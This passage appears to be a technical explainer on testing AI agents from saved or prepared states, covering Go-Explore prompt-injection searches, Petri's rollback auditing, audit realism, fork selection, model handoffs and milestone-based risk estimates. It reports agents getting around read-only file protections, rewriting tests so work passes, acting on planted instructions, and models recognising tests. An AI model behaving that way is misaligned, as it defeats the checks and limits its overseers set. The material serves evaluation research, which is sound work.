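Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used Go-Explore to test an agent for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a tool returns. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with tools for files, commands, email and the web. Some of the files it could read contained planted instructions. The search restored a saved state, tried up to 12 variations of the actions that had led there, and saved any new state. Paths were limited to six steps.

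The study counts findings and verified attacks separately. A finding is any run that triggers the detector. A verified attack also needs a causal chain, in which the agent reads planted instructions and immediately afterwards performs a dangerous operation that succeeds. Between 70 and 90% of findings were false alarms.

Refusals caused a problem that Atari games don't have. If a cell records only which tools the agent used, every refusal falls into the same cell, because the agent used none. Bhatt and colleagues report that 96% of the attempted attacks fell into a single cell, so the search had almost nothing new to save, although it had tried many different requests. They therefore also tested more detailed cells that included the user's recent messages and the tools' inputs and outputs.

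They compared the two kinds of cell in 90-second searches with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's sequence of random choices. These were the findings:

| Random seed | Tool names only | Detailed cells |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The detailed cells do much better on average only because of seed 42. Without it, both averages are 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed matters more than the algorithm's settings and that nobody should compare two versions of a search on one seed. They suggest that averages stabilize after three or four seeds, although they checked this with only one ordering of the five.

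This also weakens the other results, because the remaining 18 of the 28 runs in the main study all used seed 42. One test added bonuses for states that seemed closer to a real attack. With detailed cells, the bonuses cut the findings from 16 to 1 and the tool calls from 84 to 7. With simple cells, they raised the findings from 2 to 18, but none of the 18 was a verified attack. The increase with simple cells is a plausible example of a search learning to trigger the detector. The drop with detailed cells is less convincing, because 16 findings was already unusually high and another run without bonuses made only 4 tool calls.

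Combining the bonuses with detailed cells and prompts aimed at particular tools produced no findings and no tool calls. Yet a 180-second search that Bhatt and colleagues describe as fully optimised produced 26 findings, including five verified attacks. They recommend simple cells because the run with the most verified attacks, six, used them. But that run lasted 150 seconds and included a filter for suspicious text, while the searches in the table lasted 90 seconds and had no filter, so the simple cells may not be why it found more attacks.

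A set of experiments separate from the 28 runs used up to 100 searches, each with a different seed and 60 seconds to run. About 20 searches were enough to find four types of attack. Increasing the number to 100 raised the total to 54 attacks but found no new types. With the filter on, the searches found only one type, however many ran.

Once more searches only repeat known kinds of failure, a tester who wants new kinds should probably change the tools, prompts or detector instead of adding searches. The agent may have more than the four weaknesses found, because the detector can report only the types it has rules for and every search used the same small environment.

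The results provide little evidence about current agents. No search in the main study ran for more than three minutes. Longer searches might give different results, although searches of 20, 60 and 150 seconds produced only 0, 0 and 1 findings. The results also depend on the model. Bhatt and colleagues mention that gpt-oss-20b, a model with less safety training, produced 132 to 144 attacks, but they left it out of the study.

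### Rollback in Petri

A language model can also direct the search, as in Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, now develops it. Each test, called an audit, involves three models. The auditor gets a short description of a scenario, plays the user and makes up any tool results. The target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript afterwards.

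Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently. The auditor remembers everything, but the target has no memory of the abandoned branch. No real tools run, so the conversation is the target's whole environment and there is no sandbox to restore.

In Meridian Labs' example, the auditor plays someone near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll back the conversation, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. If the target now helps, its caution may have depended on the wording.

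This example also shows that branches can be hard to judge fairly. The target in the second branch never saw the remark about the savings, so helping with a road trip may be reasonable. But the judge reads all the branches, and in Meridian Labs' sample scoring it marks the target down for helping despite warning signs in the original message, which is unfair if the rollback removed that message.

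Branches can also look more consistent than they are if the software stores replies to save money. If the auditor rolls back and sends exactly the same message again, it would get the stored reply word for word and might take it as a second sample. Meridian Labs avoids this by storing the target's replies separately for each branch.

### Why a search with rollback gives no failure rate

Rollback helps the auditor because each attempt can build on the last. If the target refuses a blunt request, the auditor knows to try a subtler one, whereas forty ordinary forks would all send the same blunt request.

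For the same reason, the results don't measure how often the target fails. Suppose each new wording has a 10% chance of getting a bad response, and the auditor rolls back until it gets one or has tried eight wordings. A bad response will then appear in about 57% of audits. Dividing the number of bad responses by the number of branches doesn't fix this, because the chance usually changes as the auditor learns. Ordinary users can't erase a model's refusal and try again using what they learned from it. A determined attacker can do something close to this by opening a new conversation, so the adaptive search is more realistic for misuse.

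The scoring adds to the problem. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* says that the judge gives scores from 1 to 10 for all the branches together, not only for the last one, and advises users to look at differences between runs rather than the scores themselves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". An earlier version of Petri had a partial remedy, which was a separate score for clearly bad actions that the target took without hesitation or a retry (Safety Research, *Core Concepts*).

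Meridian Labs treats searching and measuring as separate jobs. Rollback is on by default in Petri, but Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for reproducible measurement of one behaviour. Rollback is off by default in Bloom, according to Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*. Turning rollback off removes the retries, but an auditor still writes the messages, so the score isn't the rate at which the model would fail with real users.

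### Whether rollback makes audits less realistic

Models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Rollback could reduce this problem, because the auditor can erase a clumsy message that made the target suspicious. It could also make the problem worse if the auditor keeps going back to try more extreme scenarios.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a judge model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so a rate near 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. They scored only the last branch of each audit, because that is usually where the auditor has "tried the hardest". Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%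 but didn't significantly change how often the target cheated.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing rollback itself. The researchers turned rollback off for their main experiments, then turned it back on to test whether extra branches were a good use of computing time. Audits with rollback had 235 turns instead of 30 and typically produced five to nine branches, depending on the target. The alternative kept a single branch and used the extra computing time on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafted four versions of each action, revised each version twice using advice from a copy of the target, and sent the one the copy judged most realistic.

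The branch with the worst behaviour was worse than anything the single-branch method produced, but it was much less realistic. Even the most realistic branch had an 18% win rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, compared with 28% for the careful single branch. With two other targets, the most realistic branch was no better than an ordinary audit without rollback.

This doesn't prove that rollback makes audits less realistic. The branches that Ahlqvist and colleagues selected were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognize as tests. The number of turns and the way of picking a transcript also changed along with rollback in the comparison. The comparison does show that the most alarming branch of a search is likely to be unrealistic, so a tester should check its realism before treating it as a sign of what users will see.

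Greater realism can also make a search less productive. Anthropic added a filter that checks the auditor's actions before the target sees them, and rewrote many of the scenarios. Together these changes reduced by a median of 47% how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. But some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the chance to misbehave now came later, among routine material, and they missed it.

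### Choosing where to fork

A search can't fork from every snapshot, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rules select snapshots by different criteria, and each causes the search to miss some kinds of failure.

Choosing saved states by novelty, as Go-Explore does, spreads the search over many situations without requiring testers to predict what will go wrong. But it works only if the cells that group similar states are neither too fine nor too coarse, and it can lead the search away from the most common failures, which may happen in ordinary states.

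Model uncertainty is another guide. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, which forks where a model is least certain of its next token, measures uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 choice has 0.33. The forks help to train models on mathematics problems, so the results don't show how well the rule finds unsafe behaviour.

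High token entropy often reflects a choice between two ways of saying the same thing. For an agent, it would be more useful to sample the next action several times and check whether the commands differ in substance. That also works with hosted models that don't reveal their token probabilities. But a model can assign nearly all its probability to a wrong action, and then neither method would pick that step to fork from.

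A judge model can instead read the run and choose a suspicious or promising moment. Safety Research's *First audit*, a tutorial for an earlier version of Petri, advises branching where the target hesitated or refused. Branching there is a sensible way to find refusals that give way under pressure, but it would miss an agent that never hesitates. Judges also tend to look too late in a run. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs of search agents, is based on the observation that a single reading tends to settle on a visible symptom instead of the earlier decision that caused it. For each requirement that the agent's evidence doesn't support, one of its checks finds the first decision the agent made without verifying it. Shen and colleagues' judges rarely named the step with the largest drop in success, which suggests that judges need such help.

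Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave a language-model judge a different task, which was to read 100 real coding sessions and choose the point in each where a given test scenario would fit most naturally. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, with no rollback. In one scenario, a file that the agent had to edit was read-only, and the three models under test got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The models showed little uncertainty, so a rule that selects points by uncertainty would probably have skipped these.

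The continuations looked almost as real as the sessions they came from, with a realism win rate of 42% compared with 43%. Audits that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios scored 29%. However, 92% of the variation in realism was between sessions, and the 90 continuations came from only ten sessions. By the design-effect formula, they give about as much information as 11 independent ones. The auditor also invented the tool results. All the sessions came from Claude models, while the models under test were from other families, so a target might have noticed that it hadn't written its own history.

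Lim and Neo can report a rate for each scenario because they fixed the 100 starting points in advance and ran one continuation from each. The rate applies to sessions steered towards that scenario from a point chosen to suit it. It is most useful for comparing models, or one model under two conditions. When they added a written rule against changing read-only files, two of the three models completely stopped changing them, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

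The simplest rule is to choose snapshots by depth. Late snapshots are attractive because the agent has built up more history and each continuation is shorter. In Bhatt and colleagues' study, 10% of the attack chains were two steps deep, 54% were three and 36% were four. The figures don't show how many attempts the search made at each depth, so we can't tell from them which depth is best. Always choosing the deepest snapshot also means returning to the few runs that got furthest, so the continuations share whatever those runs did early on.

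Depth is more useful once the search has found a failure. The tester can then work backwards, as Koren and Kochenderfer's training step does. If the coding agent rewrote the test at step 100, the tester can fork from the snapshots at steps 90, 80, 70 and so on, with the same user messages, until the rewrites become rare. The first few sets of forks take little compute because little of the run is left, and together they narrow down where the agent could still have acted differently.

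## What tests from saved states leave uncovered

A tester can fork only from saved states. Suppose the coding agent never rewrites a test in 120 forks from 20 snapshots. Even if every restored copy was faithful, the agent could rewrite tests after release, because deployment may put it in states unlike any of the 20.

The tester may have missed some kinds of state altogether. If all 20 snapshots come from the third failure of the same test, they can't reveal that the agent sometimes deletes a slow test ten minutes into a run. More forks wouldn't help. If the saved states represent a share c of the runs in deployment, and the behaviour appears at rate p in forks from them, the overall rate could be anywhere from

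cp to cp + (1 − c).

With c = 90% and p = 0, that is anywhere from 0 to 10%. Taking snapshots from randomly chosen runs mostly protects against missing common states, and 20 snapshots can easily miss a kind of state that occurs in 5% of runs.

A prepared state, which the tester built or chose and the tested agent didn't reach in that run, can also be unlike anything the agent would reach on its own. A hand-built $90 state might have a tidy repository and a short history, whereas the agent would reach that point with hundreds of messages, half-finished edits and two abandoned theories about the bug. The agent may behave better or worse from the tidy state than from one it reached itself.

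Finally, a snapshot may come from another model or an older version of the one being tested. Snapshots of the coding agent cost $90 each, so the developer will want to reuse them for the next version. But the new version might have fixed the bug for $40 and never encountered the failing test, and the history it inherits may contain mistakes it wouldn't have made.

### How models continue histories they didn't write

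*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested having one model start each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and another finish it. It paired a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven switch points ranged from the step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs had ended to the step by which half had. The second model always kept the first one's file edits. In some runs it also received the full history, with no notice that the model had changed. In others it received only the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the switch points.

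| Who did the work | Claude | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Weak model starts** | | |
| Weak model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Strong model takes over, full history | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong model takes over, files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| **Strong model starts** | | |
| Weak model alone | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Weak model takes over, full history | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Weak model takes over, files only | 60.9 | 75.4 |
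| Strong model alone | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The results for single models differ between the two halves because each half includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

A tester who forked Sol from Luna's snapshots would therefore put Sol's success rate at 67.5%, when it solves 83.7% of the same tasks on its own. Forking Luna from Sol's snapshots would make Luna look much better than it is. Sol did nearly as well as usual when it kept Luna's files but not the conversation, so most of the harm came from the conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote a history from the effect of its quality, and Sol might do just as badly after its own history with the same mistakes.

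The loss also depends on the task. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the GPT experiment on 200 questions that require searching the web, the stronger model closed about 96% of the gap despite inheriting the weaker one's history.

Even switching models for only the last reply can change the success rate. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of nine models on 200 dialogues from each of two benchmarks. One model wrote every reply except the last, and the other wrote the last. On Multi-IF, where each turn adds instructions that the answer must follow, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with the second model writing every reply. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairings, when chance alone would produce about four.

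Versions from one family are not always interchangeable either. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, the GPT-5 models could finish each other's dialogues with almost no change in score. But on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano scored about 10 points higher when continuing from GPT-5-mini's or GPT-5.2's turns than from its own. Part of that gain may come from the larger models' better answers in the earlier turns. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and replaying old histories through a new model before switching to it.

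A model may also recognise that it didn't write its history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) chose everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other side into its replies. Asked afterwards whether it had written everything itself, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models detected an insertion, while a conflicting preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual one. Matching a foreign history to the tested model's style may therefore stop the model from noticing it but not from behaving differently.

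Searching the transcripts for complaints won't reveal much of this. In another test, with 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn without being asked.

With longer agent transcripts, models sometimes relied on trivial clues. When Inspect reloaded saved messages, it added hidden tags to those from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason to think it hadn't written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. Other answers had little to do with whether a model recognized its own work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a software repair run as its own if the run had succeeded, and Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful runs.

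This matters most when the inherited history contains misconduct. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already begun to misbehave, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them when asked. A model that stops misbehaving in such a test might also stop in deployment, or it might stop only because it doesn't regard the earlier actions as its own. A developer who assumes it would also stop in deployment could overestimate how safe the model is.

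OpenAI deliberately tests unreleased models on conversation histories from other models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company takes recent user conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening turns fixed and has an unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI searches these replies for new kinds of failure and estimates how common failures will be after release. Real conversations cover far more situations than a tester could invent, but the earlier replies came from an older model, and the users were responding to that model.

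Saved histories can also go out of date. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had volunteered. It warned that these conversations might not show the same failures as current traffic, or show them at the same rates, because people now use AI differently. For the coding agent, an old snapshot would also contain old packages and tools.

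### The milestone method

A stage of a task can be so hard to reach that the tester has no snapshots of it. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) by preparing the states. They divided each task into milestones, which are intermediate steps that the agent must complete before the next part can begin. They then started the agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone and multiplied the success probabilities:

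Pr[task] = Pr[M₁] × Pr[M₂ | M₁] × … × Pr[Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁],

where M₁ means that the agent passes the first milestone, and so on.

The coding agent's milestones might be reproducing the bug, finding its cause, fixing it and publishing the repaired website. To test the bug-fixing milestone, the tester would start from a repository where the bug is reproducible and the notes correctly identify its cause.

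The method makes rare successes much easier to measure. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one 5% of the time, so it completes one run in 400. A hundred full runs would have only a 22% chance of including a success. A hundred attempts at each milestone would almost certainly include successes at both, and the variance of the resulting estimate would be about a tenth as large. Both approaches would use similar resources if each milestone took about half the task.

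Multiplication also allows strong claims from very few runs. Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones, and two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, recount how Phuong and colleagues combined these failures into a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run. Supporting a similar limit directly would take about 10,000 full runs without a success. The 40 short attempts can replace those runs only if the agent has to pass all four milestones in order, and if the prepared states are no harder than the ones it would reach on its own.

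### Comparing milestone estimates with full runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. They chose tasks with a clear sequence of steps, such as following puzzles through a series of folders, and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. For each task they did 100 full runs and 100 attempts at each milestone.

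In each initial run, the agent worked until it submitted an answer for the first milestone, and then its transcript and number of remaining messages were saved. Each attempt at the second milestone continued from a randomly chosen successful transcript, and later milestones followed the same procedure. These attempts therefore started from a history and remaining budget that the agent had reached itself, rather than from a state written by hand.

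They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer to every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. These are six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper limit | Full runs, strict | Full runs, outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
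| Debug a program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Folder puzzles | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten success rates were within the estimate's confidence interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten were above it. Two of those seven exceeded the upper limit by less than two points, which could be chance with only 100 full runs, but the gaps for the folder puzzles and the freon task are far too large to be chance.

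The multiplication therefore worked well. The estimates were too low because they covered only one route to the answer, while the agent could also skip a milestone, do the steps in a different order or make a mistake and recover. The coding agent could also fix the bug by updating a library without finding the cause. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, and Højmark and colleagues expect the error to grow with more complex tasks, which offer more routes.

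The program-modification task also shows how much the starting state can matter. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all with solutions that appeared to be poor, and every attempt at the second milestone continued from one of those seven. When the researchers replaced them with a good solution written by a person, the estimated success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The strict success rate in full runs was 1%, but one success in 100 runs is too few to show which estimate was closer.

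### What forty failed attempts can support

Phuong and colleagues' limit applies to one complete run, but a released agent may get many tries. For that case, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what one can conclude from a record with no successes (a "clean sheet"). They use the same record of ten failures at each of four milestones, and count each try at a milestone as one attempt.

The first step is to find how high the success rates could be. At 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out only rates that would have given this record a probability below 2.5%. If the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone, the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

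(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025,

so p is 8.8%. Equal rates are also the worst case for the product of the four, which gives a chance of at most p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, that the agent passes all four in a row.

The next step depends on what a failure erases. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts the last of these could come at any attempt from the fourth to the Bth. Adding up the probabilities for these B − 3 positions gives

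Pr[completes the task] ≤ (B − 3)p⁴.

This risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk because the agent has to restart from the first milestone after a failure, so a successful sequence can't begin at just any attempt. A computer-assisted proof covering every combination of rates consistent with the record raised the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. With p at 8.8%, its chance of completing the task is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same record supports only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, an agent with these success rates would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time. If the agent saves its progress only once, after the second milestone, the paper's general formula supports 20 attempts.

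A tester therefore can't interpret the forty failures without knowing how much progress an agent would keep after a failure in deployment. The coding agent would keep much of its progress, because its edits stay on disk after a failed attempt and its harness may resume a crashed run from a snapshot. An agent that gets locked out of a network after one wrong move might have to start again.

### When success depends on something the tests don't show

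The calculation also needs what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. If the agent passes milestone i at rate p_i from the prepared state, then in deployment

Pr[next attempt succeeds | h] ≤ p_i

for every history h that brings the agent to that milestone. In words, nothing that happens in deployment may give the agent a better chance than it had in the test. The forty attempts don't check this, and it isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average.

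The paper's example of how it can fail has two milestones, two attempts and an agent that keeps its progress. A hidden variable Z, fixed throughout a deployment, is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Every attempt succeeds if Z is 1 and fails if Z is 0.

For example, suppose the agent needs to get into two machines on a company's network, and 10% of companies still use a default password on all their machines. The agent gets into both machines at those companies and neither machine at the others. If each test uses a newly drawn company, the agent gets into each machine in 10% of tests. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the real chance of getting into both machines is 10%. Once the agent has entered the first machine, the company must use the default password, so the agent's chance of entering the second is 100%, not the 10% measured in the tests.

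The error grows with the number of milestones. If success at all four milestones depended on one hidden variable, forty failures would be consistent with an 8.8% chance of completing the task in four attempts. Under the transport assumption, the same failures imply a chance of at most about 0.006%.

Højmark and colleagues' way of choosing starting states would reveal the problem in this example if the snapshot keeps the same company's network. Every attempt at the second machine would continue from a successful entry to the first, so all of them would succeed. But this method needs at least one success at the first milestone, so it can't be used when every attempt at that milestone fails.

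### Where prepared states and full runs are each useful

Prepared states are often the only way to learn about the late stages of a hard task. If the agent always fails at the first milestone, no number of full runs will show how it handles the later ones. The developer should know this in advance, because a future version might pass the first milestone or a user might help the agent past it. Prepared states also give every model the same starting point and let a tester examine a dangerous situation without waiting for an agent to cause it.

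Full runs don't require the tester to know the route in advance. They include shortcuts and recoveries, and show how often the agent reaches each stage. They also preserve links between early and late events, such as the password that works on both machines. But they are expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that the coding agent rewrites tests in fewer than 1% of runs would take about 300 full runs, none containing a rewrite, and cost about $30,000.

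Tests from prepared states and tests of the whole task cannot replace each other. A success from a prepared state shows that the agent can do that part of the task, which may be enough to justify a safeguard. A failure from that state is much weaker evidence that the agent can't do the whole task, because the agent may take another route or reach the same stage in a better position.

### Combining the two

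A few full runs can reveal a large error in a forked estimate. Suppose the estimate from the forks is that the coding agent rewrites tests in 5% of runs, and the tester pays $1,000 for ten new full runs. If the agent rewrites tests in four of them, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 5% would produce four or more such runs only about once in 1,000 times. The check can't detect small errors. If the true rate were 10%, the agent would still rewrite tests in at most one of the ten runs 74% of the time.

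Testers can also use full runs to check the milestones, by counting how many of the successful runs passed every milestone in order. In Højmark and colleagues' folder puzzles, 79 of the 100 full runs ended with the right answer but only 46 met the strict criteria, so the milestones described 58% of the successes. Even a handful of successful runs would probably have revealed a gap that large.

Snapshots should come from many independent runs, because continuations from the same prefix are correlated. This is easy to overlook in a milestone test with many attempts. In the program-modification task, a hundred attempts at the second milestone shared only seven starting points. When few runs pass a milestone, the tester can make more attempts to reach it, or add a prepared state and report its results separately.

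It makes sense to compare both kinds of start at milestones the agent sometimes reaches. If the agent passes the next milestone 40% of the time from its own states and 10% from the prepared one, the transport assumption has failed there, and the tester shouldn't rely on it for later milestones. Similar rates would be reassuring but wouldn't prove the assumption, because it has to hold for every history.

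A report on forked tests should list the states they covered and how common those states are. Suppose the tester does 20 full runs of the coding agent, sorts them by what happened late in the run, and forks five times from each run in the first group and three times from each in the second:

| Late situation | Full runs | Forks | Forks with a rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same test failed three times | 8 | 40 | 12 |
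| The agent fixed the bug and all tests passed | 9 | 27 | 0 |
| The web server wouldn't start | 2 | 0 | – |
| The agent switched to another database | 1 | 0 | – |

The first group makes up 40% of runs and has a rewrite rate of 30%, which adds 12 percentage points to the overall rate. The tester has no forks for the last two groups, which make up 15% of runs, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 12 to 27%, before allowing for sampling error. Reporting only the 12 rewrites in 67 forks would hide this range.

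A tester can also use such a list to estimate how much is still missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of situations that occurred exactly once by the number of runs. Here that is 1 in 20, so the next run has roughly a 5% chance of ending in a situation not on the list. The result depends on how finely the tester sorts the runs, as with the cells in Go-Explore, so the sorting rule belongs in the report too.

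For each snapshot, the report should also state which model and version wrote the history, when, and whether the agent reached the state or the tester prepared it. The developer of a new version can test it on forks of the old snapshots and of a few new ones taken from its own runs. If the rates differ clearly between the two sets, the old snapshots may still help to compare versions, but the developer needs new ones to estimate how the new version will behave.
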